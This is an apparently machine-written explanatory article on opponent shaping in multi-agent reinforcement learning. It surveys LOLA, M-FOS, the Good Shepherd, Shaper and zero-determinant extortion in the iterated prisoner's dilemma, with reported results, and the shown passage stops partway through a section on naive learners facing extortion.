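# How sequence-model agents learn to anticipate and influence other learners by training against varied co-players

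## What is a learning-aware agent, and why do ordinary learners end up defecting?

A learning-aware agent is an artificial agent that takes into account that other agents learn from what it does. The idea belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each guided by a numerical reward. Most of these programs adjust their own behaviour to earn more reward but treat the other programs as fixed parts of the environment, ignoring that they are learning too.

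In general-sum games, where the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide, agents that ignore each other's learning often reach outcomes that leave all of them worse off than necessary. A learning-aware agent can act to influence what a co-player (any other agent in the game) learns. Researchers call this "opponent shaping", or "shaping", although the co-player need not be an adversary.

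### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence comes from the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), in which two players repeatedly choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) use the same payoffs. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

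| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Several older papers use the same table with 2 subtracted from every entry. Their IPD results appear below with the 2 added back.

Defecting earns a player 2 instead of 1 if the co-player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the co-player defects, a gain of 1 either way. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2, so a player who cooperates with probability *p* against one who cooperates with probability *q* expects 2*q* − *p* per round. Whatever *q* is, the player increases its expected payoff by lowering *p*. If both players do this until they always defect, they get 0 each, although they would get 1 each if both cooperated.

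Repetition helps only if the co-player reacts. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability *a* after seeing cooperation and with probability *b* after seeing defection. Cooperating now still costs 1, but it raises the chance of receiving 2 next round by *a* − *b*. Agents usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per round (0.96 in several of these experiments), so cooperation pays when

2γ(*a* − *b*) > 1.

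At γ = 0.96, the gap between *a* and *b* has to exceed 0.52. A co-player who ignores the past has a gap of zero, and defecting against such a player gains 1 in every round, as it would in a single game.

Tit-for-tat is a famous strategy with the widest possible gap. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a self-interested player does best against it by continuing to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is a memory-one policy, meaning that each move depends only on the previous round. Five cooperation probabilities fully describe any such policy, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Researchers like these policies because they can calculate the exact expected payoffs for any pair.

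### Why independent learners defect

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, and a set of adjustable numbers θ (its parameters) determines that rule. In policy-gradient learning the agent plays a batch of games and records the return, meaning the discounted sum of rewards. It then changes θ slightly, so that actions with better-than-usual returns become more likely. On average this moves θ uphill on the expected return *V*. For player 1, with a step size δ, the rule is

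θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₁ means the slope with respect to player 1's own parameters. The co-player's parameters θ₂ do appear, since they affect the return, but the rule treats them as constants. An agent that learns in this way is a naive learner.

The inequality above suggests that two naive learners in the IPD will move towards defection from most starting points. If *a* and *b* are picked at random between 0 and 1, the gap exceeds 0.52 only about 11% of the time. As each learner defects more, it also rewards the other's cooperation less, which shrinks the gap further.

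In experiments, naive learners do usually end up defecting. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran pairs of naive learners 50 times with exact gradients. The average return was 0.02 per round, almost exactly the payoff for permanent mutual defection, and it was the same when the gradients were estimated from sampled games. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) found that naive learners mostly defected over 300 runs, as did agents using more elaborate methods designed to converge stably. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) still take mutual defection between naive learners as their starting point in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*.

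Two difficulties lie behind this. One is non-stationarity. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed environment, but here part of the environment is another learner. Letcher and colleagues give a minimal example in which one player controls a number *x* and wants the product *xy* to be small, while the other controls *y* and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is at zero for both. Each player's gradient step would improve its own result if the other stood still, but when both take a step of size α at the same time, their squared distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 + α², so the pair spirals outwards forever.

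The other difficulty is equilibrium selection. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given co-player policy, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to one another. Folk theorems show that indefinitely repeated games of any complexity have infinitely many Nash equilibria. In the IPD, two players who always defect are in equilibrium, earning 0 each per round, and so are two tit-for-tat players, earning 1 each. A guarantee that learning converges to some equilibrium is therefore of little use, because that equilibrium may be mutual defection.

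Independent learners don't always end up defecting, though. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of each action's long-run value and usually take the action with the higher estimate. The agents start out always defecting, with estimates set optimistically high. Repeated mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting until cooperation looks better, and the agents end up at a cooperative policy called Pavlov, in which an agent cooperates if both players made the same move last time and otherwise defects.

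The proof assumes that both players read from one shared table of estimates, so whatever one learns, the other learns too. It also requires the punishment for defecting against Pavlov to outweigh the gain. With the payoffs above, a defector facing Pavlov gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round. Discounting makes that loss slightly smaller than 1, so the defector always comes out ahead. Bertrand and colleagues show that some learners avoid ending up at defection in some prisoner's dilemmas, but what they describe cannot happen in the version of the game that the main papers use.

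### LOLA: writing the co-player's learning into the rule

Foerster and colleagues proposed the first explicit remedy, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, presented at a conference in 2018. A LOLA agent does not maximise its return against the co-player as it currently is. It maximises its return against the co-player as it will be after one more step of naive learning:

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂).

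Here η is the co-player's step size. The important feature is that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁: what the co-player learns next depends on how the agent plays now. For small steps the resulting update is approximately

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁*V*₁ + δη (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

The term δ∇₁*V*₁ is ordinary naive learning, and the rest is the explicit shaping term, a product of two factors. The factor ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much the agent would gain or lose if the co-player's parameters shifted. The factor ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how the direction of the co-player's learning changes when the agent changes its policy. Their product pushes the agent towards behaviour that leads the co-player to learn something that benefits the agent.

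A stripped-down IPD makes this concrete. Let the agent cooperate with probability *a* after the co-player cooperates and *b* after it defects, and let the co-player simply cooperate with probability *q* in every round. Over a long game the average payoffs per round are

*V*₁ = 2*q* − [*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)] and *V*₂ = 2[*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)] − *q*.

Naive learning treats *q* as fixed, so it lowers both *a* and *b*, because each act of cooperation reduces the agent's payoff. But the slope of the co-player's payoff with respect to *q* is 2(*a* − *b*) − 1, so raising *a* or lowering *b* pushes the co-player towards cooperating. This benefits the agent, whose payoff rises by 2 − (*a* − *b*) per unit of *q*, which is always positive. The shaping term therefore pushes *a* up and *b* down, towards tit-for-tat. Starting from *a* = *b* = *q* = ½, it outweighs the naive pull on *a* when η is larger than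 ⅛.

In a single round, the same algebra gives the co-player a slope of −1 whatever the agent does, so the cross-derivative is zero and LOLA reduces to naive learning. Predicting the co-player's next step does not by itself prevent defection. An older method, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, computes Δθ₂ but treats it as fixed, whereas LOLA differentiates through the co-player's update to account for how θ₁ could alter it. In their IPD runs, LookAhead agents mostly defected.

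Foerster and colleagues reported these average returns per round for different pairings:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive with naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA with naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA with LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Most pairs of LOLA agents had learned something close to tit-for-tat. The researchers had not built that in, and it surprised them, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). In the middle row, the LOLA agent lifts its naive partner well above mutual defection but keeps the larger share for itself, a mild form of what game theorists call extortion. Nothing in the formula is altruistic, and no one had a good explanation for why two such agents settle on cooperation until Meulemans and colleagues supplied one in 2024.

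### What LOLA costs

To compute the shaping term, an agent needs the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which are seldom available in practice. Foerster and colleagues tested agents that instead fit a model of the co-player to its observed moves. They used the Coin Game, a grid game in which an agent gains a point for any coin it collects, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. For LOLA agents with full access, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. With fitted models this fell to about 60%, not far above the roughly 50% for naive learners, which take every coin they can reach.

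The formula also contains second derivatives, and estimates of these are noisy when an agent must work from sampled games instead of calculating returns exactly. In the IPD, the sampled version of LOLA earned 0.83 per round, compared with 0.94 for the exact version in the same set of runs, and its results varied more from run to run.

LOLA also has a short horizon. It looks one learning step ahead, or a few in later variants, while a co-player may go on learning for thousands. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) call such methods myopic and note that differentiating through many steps of another agent's learning soon becomes intractable. They also showed that the short horizon can be exploited, by training an agent with a much longer one. That agent averaged 1.27 per round against LOLA and left it with −0.09, slightly worse than mutual defection. Foerster and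 colleagues had earlier found no gain from adding a further order of look-ahead against a LOLA agent, and took this as encouraging evidence of stability.

LOLA's most awkward defect is that each agent models its co-player as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong about each other. Letcher and colleagues built a toy game to show the consequences. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and apply forces *x* and *y*. Each wants to pedal forwards, but both suffer when the forces fail to cancel, so their losses are (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*. The stable outcomes all have *x* + *y* = 1, where the losses sum to zero. LOLA riders with a step size of 0.1 overshoot to *x* + *y* = 4/3 and lose 4/9 each on average. Each pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour.

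Lu and colleagues found a more severe case in the game of Chicken, where two drivers who both refuse to swerve lose 100 each. Pairs of naive learners averaged about 0, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −85.96, which means they crashed most of the time.

An obvious fix is for each agent to model the other as a LOLA agent, which models the first as a LOLA agent, and so on. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved that if this series of corrections converges, the two agents end up with a consistent view of each other, but they also showed that it can diverge even in simple games. They then trained neural networks to produce mutually consistent updates directly. The resulting agents learned stably over a wider range of step sizes and reached near-optimal total payoffs in the IPD, but did not find tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that even consistent updates can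 push agents off a game's stable outcomes, so mistaken beliefs about the co-player cannot fully explain LOLA's failures.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found another weakness in LOLA, which may be the most damaging for anyone hoping to scale it up. LOLA had succeeded in the IPD with policies written as a table of five numbers, but when Zhao and colleagues used neural networks for the same game, it often ended in unconditional defection. They also gave two copies of a network different weights that produced identical behaviour, and a single LOLA update led to very different policies. Their own method largely removes this problem by penalising changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights, but it still needs a lot of information about the co-player. Lee and colleagues, surveying this family of methods in November 2026, note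 that its hand-derived rules still require the co-player's parameters (or a model fitted to its moves), its payoffs and its learning rule.

### Two ways for a network to learn

The agents so far have used memory-one policies, which choose each action based only on the last round, so all of their learning has to happen in their parameters, between games. A sequence model chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far. It is a neural network, either a recurrent network that carries a running summary forward or a transformer that processes the stored record.

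Such a network can adapt in two ways. In-weight learning, described above, changes the parameters through gradient steps across many games. In-context learning happens within a game, where the weights stay fixed and behaviour changes because the network receives a longer history as input. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) contrasts slow, often resource-intensive parameter updates with fast computation inside an already trained network.

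Suppose an agent plays a 100-round IPD against a co-player that always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat, and the agent isn't told which. It defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2, then identifies the type from the co-player's moves. A co-player that defects in round 1 is the constant defector, one that cooperates in both rounds is the unconditional cooperator, and one that cooperates and then defects is playing tit-for-tat. From round 3 the agent defects against either unconditional type and cooperates with tit-for-tat. It scores 199 against the cooperator, −1 against the defector and 99 against tit-for-tat. Each score is one point lower than the 200, 0 and 100 it would have earned if it had known the type from the start and played accordingly.

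The agent's weights stay fixed throughout. The next game begins with an empty history, so the agent has no information about its new partner and runs the test again. A naive learner with a memory-one policy would reach a suitable reply more slowly, by playing whole batches of games against the same co-player and taking a gradient step after each batch.

To acquire this ability, a network needs suitable training data as well as a memory. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyse why in-context learning emerges in transformers only when the training data have certain statistical properties, and why it can fade as training continues. A game-playing agent's training data depend largely on its co-players. If the agent only ever meets one fixed partner, it can store the right reply in its weights and does not need to learn how to identify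 its partner.

An agent that adapts in context learns over rounds instead of over training runs, so a co-player could in principle steer its learning on that timescale. Weis and colleagues argue on this basis that cooperation does not require the methods developed since LOLA, whether those methods differentiate through a co-player's updates or lengthen the agent's horizon to span several of them. This claim can be tested by checking whether sequence models that have long memories, meet varied co-players and maximise only their own reward come to anticipate and shape other learners, with no explicit shaping term in the training rule.

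## How did influencing a learner become an ordinary reward-maximisation problem?

LOLA has a short horizon because it must differentiate through the co-player's updates. In 2022 two groups, at the University of Oxford and at DeepMind, avoided those derivatives by letting the co-player learn over a long series of games and training the agent to increase its total reward across the series. If the agent's behaviour in an early game changes what the co-player learns, the effect appears in the agent's later rewards. The agent can therefore learn to influence the co-player through ordinary reinforcement learning, which is designed to find actions that increase later rewards.

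### The meta-game

Lu and colleagues, the Oxford group, set this up as a game on two levels. The inner game is the ordinary one, such as the IPD, and each play of it is an inner episode. The meta-game is a series of inner episodes, with the co-player updating its policy after each one, and a whole series is a meta-episode. The meta-game has the same parts as any other reinforcement learning problem:

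- The state is the pair of policies that the two players used in the last inner episode.
- The action is the agent's choice of a policy for the next inner episode.
- The reward is the agent's return from that inner episode.
- The co-player's learning rule determines how the state changes.

Against a naive learner, the agent therefore maximises

Σₜ *V*₁(θ₁(*t*), θ₂(*t*)), where θ₂(*t*+1) = θ₂(*t*) + η ∇₂*V*₂(θ₁(*t*), θ₂(*t*)).

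LOLA's objective corresponds roughly to the next game's term in this sum. The agent also no longer needs to know the formula on the right, because the co-player's learning rule is now part of the environment, as the laws of motion are for a robot learning to walk. The agent only has to observe the results of its choices.

This also deals with non-stationarity if the co-players' learning algorithms remain constant. A co-player keeps changing within the inner game, but the rule by which it changes may stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues point out that shaping is then a single-agent problem that standard methods can address.

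The stripped-down IPD used above to explain LOLA shows what there is to gain. As before, *a* and *b* are the agent's chances of cooperating after the co-player cooperates or defects, and *q* is the co-player's chance of cooperating. Suppose that *q* starts at 0.5 and that after each game the co-player changes *q* by 0.05 times the slope of its own payoff, which is 2(*a* − *b*) − 1. A meta-episode lasts 100 games. Four possible plans give these average payoffs per round:

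| Agent's plan | Agent | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Play tit-for-tat throughout | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Keep *a* = 0.64 and *b* = 0 throughout | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Play tit-for-tat for 10 games, then alternate between defection and tit-for-tat | 1.40 | 0.05 |

In the first game, constant defection earns 1 and tit-for-tat only 0.5, so an agent that considers only a single game will defect. But the co-player learns to stop cooperating with a constant defector, and after ten games defecting gains nothing more. If the agent plays tit-for-tat instead, the co-player learns to cooperate, and the agent's total reward overtakes that of constant defection in the eighth game.

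The third plan is the best fixed policy in this example. It rewards cooperation just enough for the co-player to keep learning to cooperate, and the agent keeps most of the gains. The fourth plan does better because it changes with the co-player. Once *q* reaches 1, the agent defects for one game, which earns it 2 and lowers *q* to 0.95. It then plays tit-for-tat for one game, which brings *q* back to 1.

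Lu and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they plotted one of their trained agents against a naive learner in the full IPD. The agent played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough, then alternated between defecting and a policy close to extortion. The learner's policy shifted back and forth in response.

### M-FOS: choosing a new policy for every game

In M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), the method of Lu and colleagues, a neural network called the meta-policy chooses the agent's next policy between games. For the IPD, it takes the ten numbers that describe both players' memory-one policies and outputs the five numbers of the agent's next policy. Each meta-episode has 100 inner episodes, and both players start it with random policies.

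M-FOS is "model-free" in the sense that it has no model of how the co-player learns, although in these small games it takes the co-player's exact policy as input.

The researchers trained the meta-policy in two ways. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. The other was a genetic algorithm, which tries out many randomly altered copies of a network and builds the next generation from the most successful. For each pairing they reported the better result:

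| Co-player | M-FOS | Co-player's return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-MAML | 1.33 | 0.14 |
| M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

M-MAML, a comparison method, learns a good starting policy and then updates it like a naive learner. In the same runs, LOLA earned only 0.70 against a naive learner, although it had a perfect model of how that learner updates. Only M-FOS earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation in the tournament, and it did so against every co-player except itself.

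The figure of 1.49 is close to the most an agent can earn while leaving its co-player with at least 0, which any player can secure by always defecting. That maximum is 1.5, reached when the co-player always cooperates and the agent cooperates half the time. The naive learner ended up slightly below 0, so M-FOS was also exploiting the learner's slowness. The learner takes small steps and is still cooperating when M-FOS starts to defect.

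To remove that advantage, Lu and colleagues built a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best response to it. M-FOS still earned 1.29. In these runs the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line tilted in M-FOS's favour, a pattern characteristic of the "zero-determinant" extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Nobody had programmed these strategies in, and *AI Finds A Way* reports that the researchers did not expect them.

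M-FOS's win over LOLA is less solid than it looks in the table, because it depended on the training method. M-FOS earned 1.27 when trained with the genetic algorithm, but with PPO the two cooperated and earned 0.97 and 0.98. Against the naive learner, PPO did better, earning 1.49 compared with about 1.26 for the genetic algorithm. Both co-players had exploitable weaknesses, but neither training method reliably found them all.

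M-FOS also lost to LOLA in Chicken, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. After its first update, a LOLA agent tends to commit to driving straight, and M-FOS, which has to begin with a random policy, was too late to prevent this. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

### From naive learners to self-play

When two M-FOS agents train together, the original problem recurs in the meta-game. Each agent learns independently and treats the other as part of the environment, and the outcome depends heavily on how the agents are initialised.

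Lu and colleagues handled this with a training schedule. An M-FOS agent meets a naive learner with probability λ, and otherwise meets another M-FOS agent. Training starts at λ = 1, so the agent first learns to shape naive learners. λ then falls to 0, slowly enough for the agent to stay close to the best policy for its current mix of partners. The idea comes from the tracing procedure in game theory, in which players start from a shared guess about how others behave and then adjust to each other. With this schedule, the agents earned 0.99 each, and most of their final policies resembled tit-for-tat.

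In 2026, Lee and colleagues reproduced the result against naive learners, with returns of 1.52 and −0.17, and two agents trained on the schedule came close to full cooperation. M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners did badly when paired with copies of themselves. Experience with other shapers therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't show whether starting with naive learners helps. In the Coin Game, the schedule passed Lee and colleagues' reproduction test in only one of three runs, even with the original code.

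The Coin Game needs a different design because feeding every weight of one neural network into another is impractical. For this game, M-FOS uses two recurrent networks. One plays the game and loses its memory after each inner episode. The other takes the record of the last episode as input and outputs a list of numbers that adjusts the first network's behaviour in the next. Against a PPO learner, this version scored 44.26 to the learner's −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, while two PPO learners scored 4.25 each.

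### The Good Shepherd: a policy that never changes

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) made the agent much simpler. It trains one policy that stays fixed for the whole meta-episode while the co-player learns to respond to it. The agent updates only after the meta-episode ends, using the total reward it earned. In the IPD, the policy is the usual five cooperation probabilities, so it reacts to the last round but can't distinguish the first game of a meta-episode from the fiftieth.

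The researchers trained it over 10,000 such series, each with 50 learning steps for the co-player. One version calculates the gradient through all 50 steps, so it still needs access to the co-player's learning process. The other uses evolution strategies, which add random noise to many copies of the policy, let each copy play a full series, and move the policy towards the copies that earned the most reward. This requires only the agent's own total reward.

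Balaguer and colleagues tested both versions in 12 two-player games against co-players that learned by gradient ascent, and compared the results with those of tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies. Both versions did clearly better than every alternative in the prisoner's dilemma and matched the best one in the other 11 games. That makes sense if a well-known fixed strategy is already close to optimal in most small games.

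The researchers also tested the method on people. In groups of four, participants decided how much of their money to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6, and the trained agent decided how to divide it. The agent was rewarded for the welfare of the whole group. Although it had trained only on simulated learners, it produced higher returns across 236 human groups than the four standard ways of dividing the pool that they tested. But many participants dropped out, and the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses.

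### Shaper: history and context

In a game like Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, an agent with a fixed policy can do no better than choose at random. If it favours heads, the co-player will learn to exploit that. An agent that notices what the co-player has just learned can change its own choices to take advantage before the co-player adapts again.

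In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) distinguished two kinds of memory that an agent needs to influence a learner. History is what has happened so far in the current game, which the agent needs in order to reward or punish recent moves, as tit-for-tat does. Context is what has happened over the series of games, and it shows how the co-player's policy is changing. M-FOS holds both but uses two networks to do so, while the Good Shepherd's memory covers only the last round.

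Their method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network. Such a network's hidden state, the running summary that serves as memory, normally resets to zero when a game ends. Shaper keeps its hidden state until the series ends, while the co-player's hidden state, if it has one, resets every game. Shaper's weights stay fixed during the series, so it can adapt to the co-player's learning only in context. The background section of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) presents the distinction between history and context as the key insight of this earlier work.

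Khan and colleagues first compared the methods in repeated games of fixed length against naive learners. Each cell gives the shaper's reward per round, then the learner's:

| Method | IPD | Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 1.9, −0.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | 1.4, −0.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | 1.0, 0.7 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Two naive learners | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

The Good Shepherd gained nothing in Matching Pennies, as expected. Shaper's extreme IPD result, an average of 1.9 for Shaper and −0.8 for the learner, is possible only if the learner almost always cooperates while Shaper defects in about nine rounds out of ten. The learner could have averaged 0 by always defecting but had not discovered this, so the result reflects the weakness of this particular learner as much as Shaper's skill.

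In a further test of Shaper's memory, the researchers wiped its hidden state after every game of Matching Pennies, leaving it with history but no context. Its reward fell from 0.5 to 0 in games of two rounds but stayed at 0.5 in games of 100 rounds. A long game evidently gives the agent enough time to work out the co-player's current policy from scratch.

In another test, the co-player stopped learning after two games of the IPD, at which point the agent should stop shaping and exploit the co-player's fixed policy. Shaper did so, defecting from then on whether that policy was to cooperate or defect, and earned 1.2 per round, compared with 0.75 without context. The Good Shepherd kept using its shaping strategy even though the co-player could no longer learn.

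### Larger games, and the trouble with the Coin Game

The main test was IPD in the Matrix, a game on an 8-by-8 grid. Players see only part of the grid and pick up "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The mix of coins each player carries determines its probability of cooperating, so cooperation takes a sequence of moves instead of one choice.

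Khan and colleagues ran each method 100 times against naive learners, here and in the Coin Game. The table gives the average reward per game, with the agent's own reward first and the naive learner's second:

| Method | IPD in the Matrix | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44, 21.49 | 4.63, −3.35 |
| M-FOS (evolution strategies) | 15.49, 23.88 | 3.13, 2.27 |
| M-FOS (reinforcement learning) | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.94, −0.23 |
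| Good Shepherd | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.44, −4.17 |
| Two naive learners | 5.56, 5.56 | 0.47, 0.26 |

In IPD in the Matrix, a naive learner does about four times as well with Shaper as with another naive learner, and the two agents share the rewards almost equally, unlike in the plain IPD, where the outcome is one-sided. The other successful shapers earned less than the learners they were shaping. Shaper's lead is also smaller when the two agents' rewards are combined, with a total of about 44 for Shaper and about 41 for the memoryless Good Shepherd.

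Shaper produced this outcome by picking up almost all the coins in the first 20 games, especially the defect coins, which left the learner with little except cooperate coins. Collecting these earned the learner some reward, so it learned to prefer them. By the end, cooperate coins made up about 40% of what Shaper collected and 60% of what the learner collected, compared with 10% for agents learning without a shaper. This is shaping in that Shaper steers what its co-player learns, but it does so by restricting what the learner can try, whereas tit-for-tat rewards or punishes each choice.

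In the Coin Game, the Good Shepherd did at least as well as Shaper, even though it has no memory and so shouldn't be able to retaliate. The gap between 5.44 and 4.63 is not much larger than the spread between runs, and Khan and colleagues call the two results comparable. They looked into why and concluded that the game is a poor test of shaping over extended sequences of actions, for two reasons.

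First, the current position often shows what has just happened. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just moved to the same coin, and a new one has appeared beneath them. At least one player must have taken a coin of the other's colour. An agent can see this without remembering anything, so a good score is not evidence that it uses history or context.

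The second problem is that a skilled player can win by stopping a beginner from learning at all. By the end of training, the shaping agent has played many games, while each new co-player starts untrained. The agent can reach every coin first, and a learner that never gets a coin receives no reward to learn from. The learner's poor results then look like successful shaping. Khan and colleagues recommend first checking that a new learner can become competent against an already trained opponent. They found that it could if they centred its view of the grid on its own position, and they used this version in their experiments.

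These criticisms also apply to the earlier Coin Game results for M-FOS, because M-FOS faced new learners in the original version of the game. But researchers have kept using the game, which was one of the five in Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament.

### The cost of long horizons

Training takes a lot of computation when a whole series of games is one episode, because the agent has to play the entire series to find out whether a plan worked. For IPD in the Matrix, Khan and colleagues used series of 500 games with 128 steps each. Their evolution strategies tested 1,000 variants of the network in each of 1,000 generations, or at least 64 billion steps in total. Training took about five days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Even in the ordinary IPD, M-FOS took around 2.8 million meta-episodes to complete its self-play schedule when Lee and colleagues reran it.

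Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, looked for a mathematical limit on this cost. They replaced the neural network in M-FOS with a table that has a separate entry for every situation, and proved how many steps this version needs at most before its policy is close to the best one. For an agent that reads a record of past moves, the bound grows in proportion to

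(|*S*||*A*|)^(2*nh*),

where |*S*| is the number of states in the inner game, |*A*| the number of actions, *n* the number of players and *h* the length of the record. Matching Pennies, played as a series of single rounds, has one state, two actions and two players. Each extra step of record therefore multiplies the bound by 2⁴, or 16. In the IPD, with five states, the same formula gives a factor of 10,000.

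In experiments with records of two, three and four steps, the number of games needed rose roughly as the formula predicts, though there were only three runs for each length. The researchers couldn't test games larger than Matching Pennies because the table for a larger game didn't fit in memory.

The bound is a worst case for a method that learns about each situation separately. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, which is presumably why M-FOS and Shaper can handle far larger games than the bound would suggest. The analysis also covers only the shaping of naive learners, not self-play.

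### What the meta-game left unsolved

By 2024 an agent could learn to shape others without an explicit shaping term, but only through evolution strategies, which are inefficient because they reduce a series of 64,000 steps to one total score, with no indication of which steps contributed to it. Policy gradients can use information about individual steps, and they are the usual way to train sequence models on rewards. But when Khan and colleagues used policy gradients to train M-FOS in IPD in the Matrix, it scored 7.42, not much better than a pair of naive learners and less than half of what it scored with evolution strategies. Meulemans and colleagues later traced part of this poor result to a bias in the M-FOS update, which gives too much weight to the current game.

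The other gap was the division between naive learners, which update after every game, and shapers, whose weights change only after the whole series. Weis and colleagues object to this strict separation, and Meulemans and colleagues call it fundamentally asymmetric. Agents that meet outside a laboratory have no assigned roles. The method relies on the co-player's learning rule being a fixed part of the environment, which it no longer is if both agents are trying to shape each other.

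Khan and colleagues trained Shaper only against naive learners, but they tested the trained agents against each other in IPD in the Matrix. Two Shapers earned 16.48 each, less than either player earned when Shaper met a naive learner. When Shaper played M-FOS, they earned 7.32 and 5.08 respectively, and two Good Shepherds earned nothing. Among these early methods, only M-FOS had a procedure for training shapers against each other. This procedure produced cooperation in the IPD, but, as with LOLA, no one yet had a good explanation of why.

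## Why can training with both naive and learning-aware co-players turn extortion into cooperation?

Meulemans and colleagues offered an explanation in a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them. When two such agents then train against each other, each earns more by cooperating, so they shift from extortion to cooperation. The argument builds on a game-theory result about how much one player can impose on another.

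### An extortion strategy, worked through

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the ratio between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies zero-determinant because the proof works by setting a determinant to zero.

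The extortionate ones have two settings. The extortion factor χ is the ratio of the extorter's payoff to the co-player's, with both measured from the payoff for mutual defection (0 in this game). The other setting, φ, determines how readily the extorter departs from repeating its own last move, and it doesn't affect the ratio. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the extorter cooperates with these probabilities:

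| Last round (extorter's move, co-player's move) | General formula | χ = 3, φ = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated (CC) | 1 − φ(χ − 1) | 5/7 |
| Cooperated, defected (CD) | 1 − φ(1 + 2χ) | 0 |
| Defected, cooperated (DC) | φ(χ + 2) | 5/7 |
| Both defected (DD) | 0 | 0 |

For these to be valid probabilities, φ must be greater than 0 and at most 1/(1 + 2χ), which is 1/7 when χ = 3.

The extorter in the last column plays like tit-for-tat, except that it returns only five out of seven acts of cooperation. It never cooperates after a defection. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction *y* of the rounds, the extorter therefore cooperates in 5*y*/7 of them over a long game. The extorter earns 2*y* − 5*y*/7 = 9*y*/7 per round and the co-player earns 10*y*/7 − *y* = 3*y*/7, so the extorter earns three times as much for any *y* above zero. Press and Dyson proved that the co-player can't change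 this ratio by remembering more of the game or by changing strategy quickly.

Both players earn 0 if the co-player always defects, but if it always cooperates, it earns 3/7 and the extorter earns 9/7. The co-player can only raise its own payoff by cooperating more, and whenever it does, the extorter's payoff rises three times as much.

Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/3 gives tit-for-tat. As χ rises, the extorter's payoff against a full cooperator approaches 1.5 and the co-player's approaches 0, so the co-player has almost no incentive to cooperate when χ is very high. The best fixed policy in the 100-game example above cooperates with probability 0.64 after cooperation and never after defection. This is an extortion strategy with χ of about 4.9.

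### Why a naive learner gives in

Suppose a naive learner starts by always defecting against the extorter with χ = 3. Cooperating once lowers its payoff by 1. In the next round the extorter cooperates with probability 5/7, and if it does, the learner's payoff rises by 2, so the average net gain is 10/7 − 1 = 3/7. Press and Dyson's general formula for the slope of the learner's payoff at this point gives the same figure.

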